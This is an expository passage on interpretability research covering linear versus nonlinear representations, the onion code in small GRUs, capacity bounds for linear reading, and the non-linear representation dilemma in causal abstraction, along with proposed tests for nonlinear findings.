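*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) offers one way to define "almost linearly readable" precisely. Its weaker standard requires only that a threshold on some weighted sum separate the inputs that have a feature from those that don't. Its stricter standard requires a weighted sum plus a constant that stays within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the feature's value on every input. The difference matters when the next layer combines features, because two features can each meet the weaker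 standard even when no threshold on a weighted sum separates the inputs that have both from the rest.

For three-token sequences in the toy model, the best linear readout of "b is first" (1 when true, 0 when false) is b's coefficient minus 0.28, which is off by at most 0.28. No linear readout has a smaller maximum error, because the states for (a, a, a), (a, b, b), (b, a, a) and (b, b, b) lie on one line, with b coefficients of 0, 0.56, 1 and 1.56.

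An error of 0.28 is small enough for a threshold to detect one feature, but too large for combining features reliably. Suppose the network's next layer checks whether two features are present by adding this readout to an equally noisy readout of the other feature. The total could be as low as 1.44 when both are present and as high as 1.56 when only one is, so no threshold is guaranteed to work. Making each layer of the code 0.1 times the size of the previous one, instead of 0.4 times, would cut the error to 0.055.

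For "b is second", no linear readout gets the worst-case error below 0.5, which is also the error of a readout that ignores the state and always outputs 0.5. This is again because the state for (a, b, a) is a weighted average of the states for (b, a, a) and (a, a, a). A linear readout that stays within $\varepsilon$ of 0 on those two states can be at most $\varepsilon$ on (a, b, a), where it should be close to 1. The same limit applies to the third position, and a smaller factor does not lower it for either position.

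### Writing linearly and reading linearly

A defender of the hypothesis can define the features differently. Elhage and colleagues require only the map from features to activations to be linear, and they note that nonlinear codes can be seen as linear ones "with more exotic features". In the onion code, these would be 270 features, "b at position 1", "b at position 2" and so on, with the vectors $b$, $0.4b$ and $0.16b$. The toy model's memory is exactly the sum of the vectors for the features present, so on this description the network writes linearly and only its readout is nonlinear.

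Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that writing a feature and reading it involve different mathematical objects. A feature's vector and a probe's weights are stored as lists of the same length, but they respond differently to a change of units. If every activation doubles, the feature's vector doubles too, while the probe's weights must halve to give the same answer. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

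The defence is legitimate, but it has drawbacks. Zhang and McCoy object to treating each pair of position and content as a separate concept, because this increases the number of concepts and hides how they are related. They prefer a tensor product representation, which multiplies every entry of a token's vector by every entry of a position's vector. The onion code is the extreme case in which each position's vector is a single number (1, 0.4 or 0.16). Reading position 2 linearly in their scheme would require a number that gives 1 when multiplied by 0.4 but 0 when multiplied by 1, and no such number exists.

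The vectors for b at different positions are also parallel, which more recent versions of the hypothesis exclude. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) require that each dictionary entry have length one, and that a combination of a few entries never be much shorter than the vector of strengths that produced it. In such a dictionary, "b at position 1" and "b at position 2" would be the same entry listed twice. Giving one a strength of 1 and the other a strength of −1 would produce a vector of length zero, which violates the second requirement.

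A dictionary with 30 entries, one per token, would meet these requirements. The strengths would be 1, 0.4 and 0.16, and a linear readout could recover them exactly. But recovering the sequence takes one more step, such as translating a strength of 0.56 into "positions 2 and 3". Calling $x$ the feature in the one-axis example leaves a similar step undone.

The description with 270 features works only if each feature is fully present or absent. If features could be partly present, "b at position 1" with strength 0.4 would produce the same state as "b at position 2" with strength 1, and no readout, linear or nonlinear, could distinguish them. Relabelling therefore satisfies Olah's addition condition only by giving up intensity. Changing coordinates doesn't help, because an invertible linear map sends $b$ and $0.4b$ to parallel vectors.

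### When each channel has its own scale

These failures are exact in the toy model but less exact in trained GRUs. Csordás and colleagues describe a token as having the same direction at every position, but their edit gives each channel its own scale. If the scales shrink at different rates, the vectors for token b at different positions are only nearly parallel.

Garg and colleagues prove that a network can represent many features with nearly parallel vectors and still read each one with a linear probe. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) have a cosine of 0.9, but the probes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) separate them perfectly. Each probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors, but the feature vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

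Suppose b occupies two channels, and its scale is multiplied by 0.4 per position in one and by 0.2 in the other. Its vectors are (1, 1) at position 1 and (0.4, 0.2) at position 2, about 18 degrees apart. A probe with weights 5 and −5 outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so a linear probe can distinguish the two positions.

The weights grow quickly as positions are added. With a third channel that shrinks by a factor of 0.1, the probe for position 3 needs weights of about 17, −50 and 33. With nine channels and factors of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, the probe for position 9 needs a weight of about 174,000. An error of one part in 100,000 in that channel would then move the readout by 1.7, more than the difference between present and absent. Olah's phrase "up to some amount of noise" is therefore important, because noise can make a code useless in practice even if it is linearly readable in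 exact arithmetic.

A trained network can do better by spreading each token over more channels than this. But 64 channels cannot hold 270 linearly independent vectors, and linear probes failed almost completely on whole sequences at that size, which suggests that the different rates did not produce a usable linear code.

The scaling condition also fails less severely when the channels have separate scales. In the two-channel example, halving the vector for position 2 gives (0.2, 0.1), which points in a different direction from the vector for position 3, (0.16, 0.04). Position then depends partly on direction and partly on magnitude, as in the spiral code that Momeni and colleagues found for phonemes. The possible codes range from the toy model to separate subspaces.

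### How many dimensions linear reading costs

Garg and colleagues show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear reading can take more dimensions than linear writing. They treat the two as separate hypotheses, calling linear writing "linear representation" and linear reading "linear accessibility". Linear accessibility means that one weighted sum per feature recovers that feature's value.

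Let $d$ be the number of dimensions, $m$ the number of features, and $k$ the largest number of features active on any input. Each feature's value lies between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in any recovered value. If the reader may be nonlinear, a standard result from signal processing says that

$$d = O\left(k \log \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

dimensions are enough. If the reader must be linear, the network needs at least

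$$d = \Omega_\varepsilon\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

dimensions, and $O_\varepsilon(k^2 \log m)$ are enough. The symbol $O$ means "at most a constant times", $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times", and the subscript means that the constant depends on $\varepsilon$.

The nonlinear reader picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all the lists that would produce the observed state. A linear reader can't search like this, so its output includes interference from the other active features. To keep the total interference below $\varepsilon$, Garg and colleagues use random vectors whose overlaps are all smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. This requires a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is where the square comes from.

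The lower bound shows that most of these dimensions are necessary however the vectors are chosen. With too few dimensions, some probe overlaps with at least $2k$ other features by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input with those $k$ features active causes a readout error of more than $\varepsilon$.

The table evaluates the three formulas for one million features, using natural logarithms and setting the unknown constants to 1.

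| | Formula | $k = 10$ | $k = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear reading, enough | $k \ln(m/k)$ | 115 | 216 |
| Linear reading, needed | $k^2 \ln(m/k) / \ln k$ | 500 | 1,445 |
| Linear reading, enough | $k^2 \ln m$ | 1,382 | 5,526 |

Because the constants are missing, these are not real network sizes, but the growth is informative. Doubling the number of active features slightly less than doubles the figure for nonlinear reading. The figures for linear reading grow by factors of 2.9 and 4. (The lower bound applies only if $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.07 for $k = 10$ and 0.2 for $k = 20$.)

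The proof for random vectors does give a constant. For $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it guarantees success with about 88,000 dimensions, though a network might need far fewer.

These bounds concern interference between active features and do not explain the onion code, which is harder to read than the codes in the theorem. The nonlinear reader above would decode the state $0.4b$ as b at position 1 with strength 0.4, because that has a smaller sum than b at position 2 with strength 1. The GRU decodes it correctly because its code relies on features being all or nothing and on each position holding one token, neither of which the theorem assumes. Garg and colleagues mention the onion code among the alternatives to linear representation whose capacity still needs a formal analysis.

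### What the counterexample proves

Csordás and colleagues claim to have refuted the strong hypothesis but not the weak one. They accept that there is ample evidence for linear encodings, including the position and pair subspaces in their own larger networks. They state the strong hypothesis as the claim that linear encodings are entirely sufficient for a mechanistic analysis of a model. This wording weakens the "exotic features" defence, because a list of 270 vectors describes how the network writes its state, but explaining how it gets the tokens back out also requires describing how it picks the largest component and subtracts it.

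One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all features, even if it comes from networks as small as these. But their small size limits what we can conclude about other models. Csordás and colleagues say very large networks on complex tasks "may also" find nonlinear solutions. Their experiments neither support this nor rule it out.

The result is clearer in the format that Lee and colleagues propose, which specifies the model, location, feature and data. For random sequences of up to nine tokens, the final state of the 1,024-channel GRU represents the tokens at all positions linearly, but that of the 64-channel GRU does not. Barez and colleagues cite the onion code among their counterexamples and call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which fits these results better than calling it true or false.

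Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be mathematically linear, it would be "back to the drawing board", and questions such as how to think about weights would reopen. Weights are easier to think about when features are linear, because multiplying the vector that one layer writes for a feature by the weights with which the next layer reads it gives that feature's contribution, whatever else the state contains. In the onion code, the same calculation gives b at position 2 a score of 0.4, but whether the network outputs b also depends on whether it has already removed a.

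Csordás and colleagues quote Olah's warning to explain why counterexamples matter. But the warning is about representations in general. A nonlinear code in some small GRUs does not invalidate an analysis of weights when the features involved are linear, though it does mean that researchers have to check that they are linear in the network they are studying.

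## 2025: the proof that unrestricted nonlinear maps fit any algorithm

Linear methods can miss a code like the onion representation, but letting researchers translate a network's hidden states with any function goes too far. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network fits every algorithm that gives the same outputs.

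### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues illustrate causal abstraction, the theory of when a network implements an algorithm, with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. For example, (aa, bb) and (ab, ab) give "yes", and (aa, ab) gives "no".

The natural algorithm first computes $P$, whether the first pair is equal, and $Q$, whether the second pair is equal. It then answers "yes" if $P$ and $Q$ have the same value. Another algorithm could compute only $P$ as an intermediate variable and do everything else in a single step. Both algorithms give the same answer on every input, so we can't tell from the network's outputs which one it uses.

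Interchange interventions can distinguish them because they change an intermediate variable. For example, the base input (aa, ab) and the source input (ba, aa) both give "no". Replacing the base's $P$ with the source's makes the algorithm treat both pairs as unequal and answer "yes". If some part of the network holds $P$, copying that part from the source run into the base run should also produce "yes".

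Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand with separate neurons for $P$ and $Q$. With three possible objects, there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable and 531,441 for swapping both variables from different sources. The network matched the algorithm on all of them. Trained networks usually match only partially, and researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

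Trained networks rarely reserve particular neurons for a variable. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that translates the hidden state into new coordinates. They assign some coordinates to each variable and leave the rest for everything else. The rotation that Csordás and colleagues learned for their GRUs is one such map, and a swap of $P$ works the same way with any other:

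$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big([\phi(h_{\text{source}})]_P,\ [\phi(h_{\text{base}})]_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The assignment of coordinates matters because matching effects alone do not show where the network represents each variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

In most studies, $\phi$ is linear. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible matrix, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses a rotation and takes high accuracy to mean that the model implements the proposed algorithm. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be linear.

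### What the theorem assumes

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, some invertible $\phi$ gives 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The proof covers all swaps that use values the network can produce from actual inputs, including values from runs with earlier swaps.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the inputs are countable, meaning that they could be listed, even if the list never ended. This holds for texts and digital images. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in every layer, and it must give the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

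The fourth assumption is that distinct inputs produce distinct hidden states at every layer. Without it, a hidden state might not contain enough information to work out the algorithm's variables. Pimentel and colleagues relied on a similar assumption in their 2020 argument about BERT.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights satisfies this assumption with probability one, even though normalisation discards a vector's length. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extended the result to trained models and to the state at the last token alone. Two texts can produce the same state only if the weights take exceptional values, which gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of reaching. Their proof requires smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. They also ran billions of comparisons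 on six language models and found no two texts with the same state.

Nikolaou and colleagues can recover the input text from the hidden states at every position of one layer. Their algorithm tries each token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for each later position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as computing the inverse efficiently. The theorem does not limit how much computation $\phi$ may do.

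The fifth assumption is that every output is reachable, meaning that at each layer, at least one hidden state leads the rest of the network to score that output above all others. This fails, for example, if the last layer receives a single number $h$ and gives three outputs the scores $-h$, 0 and $h$. The middle output never has the highest score on its own, because one of the others is larger unless $h$ is zero, and then all three tie. Language models have many more outputs than dimensions, so some tokens could be unreachable in the same way, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

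### How to build the map

A toy network shows how the proof works. Its hidden state has two numbers. The rest of the network answers "yes" if the first is positive and "no" if it is negative, and ignores the second. The network receives only four inputs:

| Input | First pair equal ($P$)? | Second pair equal ($Q$)? | Hidden state $h$ | $\phi(h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: aa, aa | yes | yes | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
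| 2: aa, ab | yes | no | (−1, 0.2) | (2, 2) |
| 3: ab, aa | no | yes | (−1, 0.3) | (3, 3) |
| 4: ab, ab | no | no | (1, 0.4) | (4, 4) |

By this layer, the network has already computed the answer, and nothing later depends on $P$ separately. We can still build a map that appears to find $P$.

The map identifies the input from the hidden state and writes the input's number into both coordinates. We assign the first coordinate to $P$, so that 1 and 2 mean "equal" and 3 and 4 mean "unequal". The second coordinate holds everything else.

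Now we swap $P$ from input 3 into input 1, which gives the coordinates (3, 1). In the algorithm, the first pair is now unequal and the second is still equal, so the output should be "no". No input produces (3, 1) without a swap, so we can choose what $\phi^{-1}$ returns for it. We choose an unused state with a negative first number, such as (−1, 3.1), and the network outputs "no".

The same trick works for all 12 combinations of two different inputs. For example, swapping $P$ from input 4 into input 2 gives (4, 2). Both pairs are then unequal, so $\phi^{-1}$ returns (1, 4.2) and the network outputs "yes". Each combination gets its own state, which keeps the map invertible. In the other four swaps, the base and source are the same input, so nothing changes and the output stays correct. The interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore 100%.

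The general proof follows the same steps. Even an infinite list of inputs leaves most real numbers unused, so the map can give each input its own number in every coordinate. The combinations that swaps create also form a list. If a hidden state gives one output the strictly highest score, so do all states close enough to it, because the network is continuous. No list can contain all of these states, so $\phi^{-1}$ can always return an unused one that gives the required answer.

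An invertible map can't add information about the input, but it can change how that information affects the output. In the toy network, the second number has no effect on the output until the map uses it to set the sign of the first. The map therefore performs the computation that the experiment attributes to the network.

No linear map can do this here. Inputs 1 and 4 both have a first number of 1, and swapping $P$ between them should change the answer from "yes" to "no" in both directions. A linear swap adds some amount to the first number in one direction and subtracts the same amount in the other, so it can make the number negative in at most one direction.

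The theorem doesn't cover networks that cannot do the task, but its construction suggests that a map can reach almost perfect accuracy on them too when there are many inputs. If the toy network answered all four inputs wrongly, a map could still get 12 of the 16 swaps right, because it fails only when the base and source are the same input. With a million inputs, it would fail on only one swap in a million.

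Limited numerical precision only partly prevents an unrestricted nonlinear map from fitting an arbitrary algorithm. A coordinate that identifies any text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 312 bits, far more than a 32-bit number holds. But telling a million test sentences apart takes only 20 bits, which a 32-bit number can hold.

### Maps trained on a small network

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about both the hidden states and the network. In their experiments, they trained maps of limited size and tested them on swaps not in the training data.

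They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the state as it is, and a search picks the neurons for each variable. The linear map is a rotation or reflection. The nonlinear map is a RevNet, a neural network whose steps are exactly reversible. Each step computes a function of one half of the entries and adds the result to the other half, so subtracting that result undoes the step. Adding layers or widening them makes a RevNet more complex.

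The first task was hierarchical equality, in which each object was a vector of four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000.

With linear maps, accuracy for $P$ and $Q$ fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had by then combined the two variables into an answer. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The network may keep $P$ and $Q$ in a nonlinear format, or the map may rebuild them from traces of the input.

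Results on untrained networks show that the second explanation is possible. When the network had random weights, the most complex maps still reached more than 80% accuracy in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached high accuracy too.

Accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map for one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in one step. The theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the cause. No two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same hidden state, but the network had pushed together the states of inputs with the same $P$ and $Q$. In the third layer, the closest such states were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differ in $P$ or $Q$. The corresponding distances between the inputs themselves were 0.085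 and 0.16.

The RevNet could fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy when trained and tested on the same 1,000 swaps, but it never exceeded 55% on the full training set. So the information was present, but the map was too small to use it for so many inputs. Testing with a trained nonlinear map can therefore still rule out some algorithms, although the result may depend on the map's size.

### A network with a known algorithm

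In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues controlled which algorithm the network used. The input was three pairs of objects, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ were true if the two objects in the first, second and third pairs, respectively, were equal. The task was to compute "($A$ and $B$) or ($B$ and $C$)". One algorithm computes the two bracketed parts, then combines them with "or". The other computes $B$ and, separately, "$A$ or $C$", then combines them with "and". Both algorithms always give the same answer.

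They trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in particular neurons of its second layer, and another to do the same for the second algorithm. They then tested both algorithms on each network. The table gives the approximate interchange-intervention accuracy from the second layer onwards.

| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, same algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Nonlinear map, other algorithm |
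|---|---|---|---|
| Two "ands", then "or" | 100% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| One "or", then "and" | 100% | 65% | 100% |

Linear maps picked out the right algorithm in both cases, but nonlinear maps could barely distinguish the two. The nonlinear maps must have used more than the variables the network learned to store. In the first network, for example, "$A$ and $B$" and "$B$ and $C$" are both false whenever $B$ is false, so they do not reveal whether $A$ or $C$ is true. To predict what happens when a swap makes $B$ true, the map has to recover $A$ or $C$ from other traces of the input.

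### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. For example, after a sentence introducing Juana and Kristi, the text continues "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to choose Juana over Kristi.

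The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which is true if the giver is the person named first. If it is true, the algorithm outputs the second name, and otherwise the first. In the example, the giver is named second. Replacing the variable's value with its value from a sentence about other people, in which the giver is named first, should change the output to Kristi.

Only the two larger models learned the task. But with random weights, models of all four sizes reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy under a nonlinear map. A nonlinear map could also match the two smaller models to the algorithm after full training, though less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the hidden states of these models come to point in similar directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the relevant information.

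They followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect accuracy at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized model. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, with a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

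The training and test data in these tests shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on different names, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The maps for the random model had probably learned something about the particular names rather than a general way to read the order of the sentence.

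Failing to find a map is weaker evidence than finding one that works on new names. The researchers repeated the main test on five training runs of the largest model, and in one run they found no good map even though the model had learned the task. They think the map's training was probably at fault. In a random model, the map's loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then suddenly dropped, so a search that stopped before the drop would have missed the map.

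### The dilemma

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses but stores nonlinearly. If they allow any invertible map instead, they will find the variables of every algorithm that gives the right outputs, including variables the network does not use. Between these extremes, more complex maps tend to give higher accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

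Probing researchers faced much the same trade-off and never resolved it. Interchange interventions seemed to avoid it, but a powerful enough map can make the network respond to information it would otherwise not use, as in the toy example.

The failed subspace swaps in the small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues show that allowing only linear maps can miss information the network holds. Low scores are harder to interpret when nobody knows how the network works. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic problems, using learned rotations in two versions of a model. On new problems, swaps gave the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The models may not represent the carry at that point in the computation, or they may represent it in a form that a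 rotation cannot isolate. The result still shows that a linear search can fail, which makes a high score from one more informative.

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see the Pythia results as support for linear representation, because the linear maps improved along with the model, but they say they cannot formalize this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself.

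They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear code. In language models, linear maps may miss little. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. However, most causal studies have used linear maps, which are poorly suited to finding one.

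## Which nonlinear findings can still count as evidence

An unrestricted map can fit any algorithm, so a high score from one is not evidence of how a network works. Researchers have proposed several further tests for nonlinear findings. The onion edit of Csordás and colleagues is a useful case for these tests because it predates the theorem and uses a much more limited map.

### The triviality argument in philosophy

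Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that if computing only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states, almost anything computes almost anything. Suppose a program's state goes on, off, on, off. A rock passes through four slightly different physical states in four seconds, and we can label them on, off, on, off. David Chalmers replied that a system really implements a program only if it has separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, with matching causal relations between them.

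Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, who helped develop the theory of causal abstraction, discuss this history with Jacqueline Harding in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They consider Sutter and colleagues' theorem a still stronger triviality argument because it holds even when each variable has its own coordinates and swaps have the right effects.

They accept the result. In their minimal sense, a network implements an algorithm if some invertible map makes the two match, because such a map would let someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they say that not every true claim of this kind explains much.

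One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality. It computes $P$, whether the first pair is equal, but never uses $P$ because it computes the answer directly from all four objects. It has no variable for $Q$, whether the second pair is equal. But if we define $Q$ as "$P$ and the answer have the same value", the circuit implements the algorithm that compares $P$ with $Q$. Under this description, setting $P$ to false also means rewiring the circuit so that it answers "yes" when the second pair is unequal. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that people who refuse to call this an implementation are really objecting that it is a poor explanation, since it may not predict what the circuit does with new kinds of objects.

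They also write that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn, even with reversible networks, but this was true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. Trained maps for the other algorithms came close to perfect accuracy, so the difficulty of learning a map offers little protection against spurious findings.

### Fixing the format in advance

One safeguard is to choose the form of the code before fitting, for reasons independent of the fit. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of conference slides, proposes taking constraints from linguistics, such as rules for vowel harmony. These constraints narrow the choice of algorithm but not the choice of map, and the theorem applies to a linguist's algorithm as much as to any other, so the researcher also has to commit to a format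 for the code.

The onion edit does fairly well on this test. Csordás and colleagues based its shrinking scales on the network's gates, which they could inspect without fitting a map. However, it was their third hypothesis, and their formula has more parameters than the gates seem to require. If all channels close together, one scale per position should be enough for the whole state, but the edit uses four learned numbers for every channel. In large networks, these extra parameters probably let it imitate separate subspaces.

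An edit with one shared scale per position could not do this, because it would change the same channels at every position. If it worked at size 64 and failed at size 1,024, that would be much stronger evidence for an onion code than the published edit. Csordás and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Charging for complexity

Researchers could also penalize a map's complexity and report accuracy at each level of complexity, as some have done for probes. For Pythia, such a curve shows that the simplest map that works became simpler during training. The eight-layer map's nearly perfect score alone would not show this change.

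Deciding what counts as simple is difficult. The table compares the number of learned parameters and the success rates of the onion edit and a rotation.

| Channels | Numbers in onion edit | Numbers in rotation | Onion edit succeeds | Position swap succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1,632 | 1,128 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 2,176 | 2,016 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 8,704 | 32,640 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 34,816 | 523,776 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

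The onion edit and the rotation are about equally complex at size 64, but at size 1,024 the onion edit works almost as well with one fifteenth of the parameters. Counting parameters would thus favour an onion code in a network whose gates show separate groups of channels for each position. But if those groups consist of whole channels, as Csordás and colleagues report, a list that assigns each channel to a position could replace the rotation. That list would be simpler than either map, so the result of the comparison depends on which maps the researcher includes.

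Csordás and colleagues did not report a full curve, but their control with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed at 1 gives one point for a simpler edit. At size 64, fixing them removes only 128 of the 2,176 learned numbers, yet accuracy fell to 21%. The edit's success therefore depends much more on letting the scales shrink than on how many numbers it learns.

### Untrained networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis test. (The title alludes to a brain-imaging experiment that found apparent activity in a dead salmon.) The null hypothesis is that random computation would produce an equally good explanation. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ networks with random weights and count the number $k$ that score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is

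$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

With 19 random networks that all score lower than the real one, this gives 1/20, or 0.05.

The nonlinear maps for Pythia would fail this test, because they also scored 100% on random models. Passing the test is less informative than failing it. For the small hierarchical-equality network, the most complex maps scored over 80% with random weights and nearly 100% after training. That difference could be statistically significant even if the map itself did much of the computation in both cases.

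The control also doesn't show which algorithm a trained network learned. When Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one of two equivalent algorithms, nonlinear maps fitted the other algorithm almost perfectly. Researchers need to test rival algorithms on the same network as well.

Csordás and colleagues do not report results for untrained networks. The onion edit would almost certainly fail on them, because it changes one token and relies on the network to output all the others correctly. Their networks trained without feedback are a harder control, because they can do the task but store the sequence differently. At size 64, the edit succeeded about half as often on these networks.

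An untrained control would be more informative for the onion probe, which supplies its own decoder. An untrained GRU's gates typically start near one half, so each new token roughly halves what remains of the earlier ones. A probe that peeled off tokens one at a time, starting with the latest, might read part of the sequence from a network that had learned nothing.

### Generalising to new inputs

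Both sides of the debate want a map to work on inputs that weren't used to fit it. The maps for the random Pythia model failed this test when the names were new. Geiger, Harding and Icard want this kind of explanation mainly because it helps with prediction. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing $P$ with $Q$, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), where variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task. One such change would be to give a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

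*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that included a test of this kind. Entrants had to locate causal variables in language models, and the organisers scored them on private data, which for indirect object identification contained names and objects absent from the public data. One team achieved significant gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. These gains make it less likely that the projections had memorised names, but they don't establish that the models store the variables nonlinearly, because a flexible projection can learn a general computation of its own.

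The maps for the random hierarchical-equality network also worked on most swaps outside the training data, and Sutter and colleagues say they do not know why the maps generalise so well. Success on new examples of the same kind is therefore weaker evidence than success on inputs that differ from the training data in some planned way.

Csordás and colleagues tested the onion edit on new sequences, but not on new tokens, positions or lengths. The edit can't handle a new token because it needs a learned vector for each one, but it could handle new combinations of token and position. Researchers could fit it without any edits that involve b at position 5, then combine b's vector with the scale for position 5 to construct that edit. They could also fit the scales on positions 1 to 6 and use the formula to predict the scales for positions 7 to 9. Neither prediction would be possible with a list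 of 270 unrelated vectors, one per token and position. Csordás and colleagues don't report either test.

### States the network really enters

An intervention may also create a state that no input produces, and the network's response to that state may reveal little about normal operation. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues) proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. The paper also reports unnatural states in tests of three common methods, including one that uses linear maps, so the problem is not limited to nonlinear methods.

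Moving a state outside the region that real inputs produce is often harmless, for instance when the change is only along directions that later layers ignore. But it can also produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. In one of the paper's examples, a small network chooses class A if any of three ReLU units is active. Real A inputs activate the first or second unit. Adding the average difference between A and B to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third unit. The network then answers A as expected, but through a unit that real A inputs never activate.

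To reduce this risk, Grant and colleagues train the map to bring each edited state closer to the average of real states with the intended values. In a synthetic test, this reduced a measure of the distance between edited and real states from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. In a related test, maps that produced less natural states also transferred less well to new classes.

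An overly strict standard would reject good explanations. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping activations in a subspace can create an "interpretability illusion" by acting through directions that are normally inactive. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) shows that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. Grant and colleagues have no general rule for which departures from normal activations are harmful, and think it depends on the researcher's claim.

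The test also does not rule out the maps in the theorem. In the toy network that illustrated the proof, swapping $P$ from input 3 into input 1 should give a state in which $P$ is false and $Q$ is true. The map returned (−1, 3.1), which is far from any real state, but it could have returned (−1, 0.3001), which is almost identical to the real state for input 3 and gives the same answer.

In the toy onion model, editing the state for the sequence a, b, c to replace b with d gives exactly the state that the model reaches after reading a, d, c. Csordás and colleagues do not report whether this holds in trained GRUs, but researchers could easily check by running the network on the new sequence and measuring how far its state is from the edited one.

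### Whether the network uses the code

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that something inside a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the representation can be wrong. They also expect an explanation to generalise better if its variables are "native to how the system works". The second number in the theorem's toy network carries information about a property but fails the second requirement, because the network doesn't use that information.

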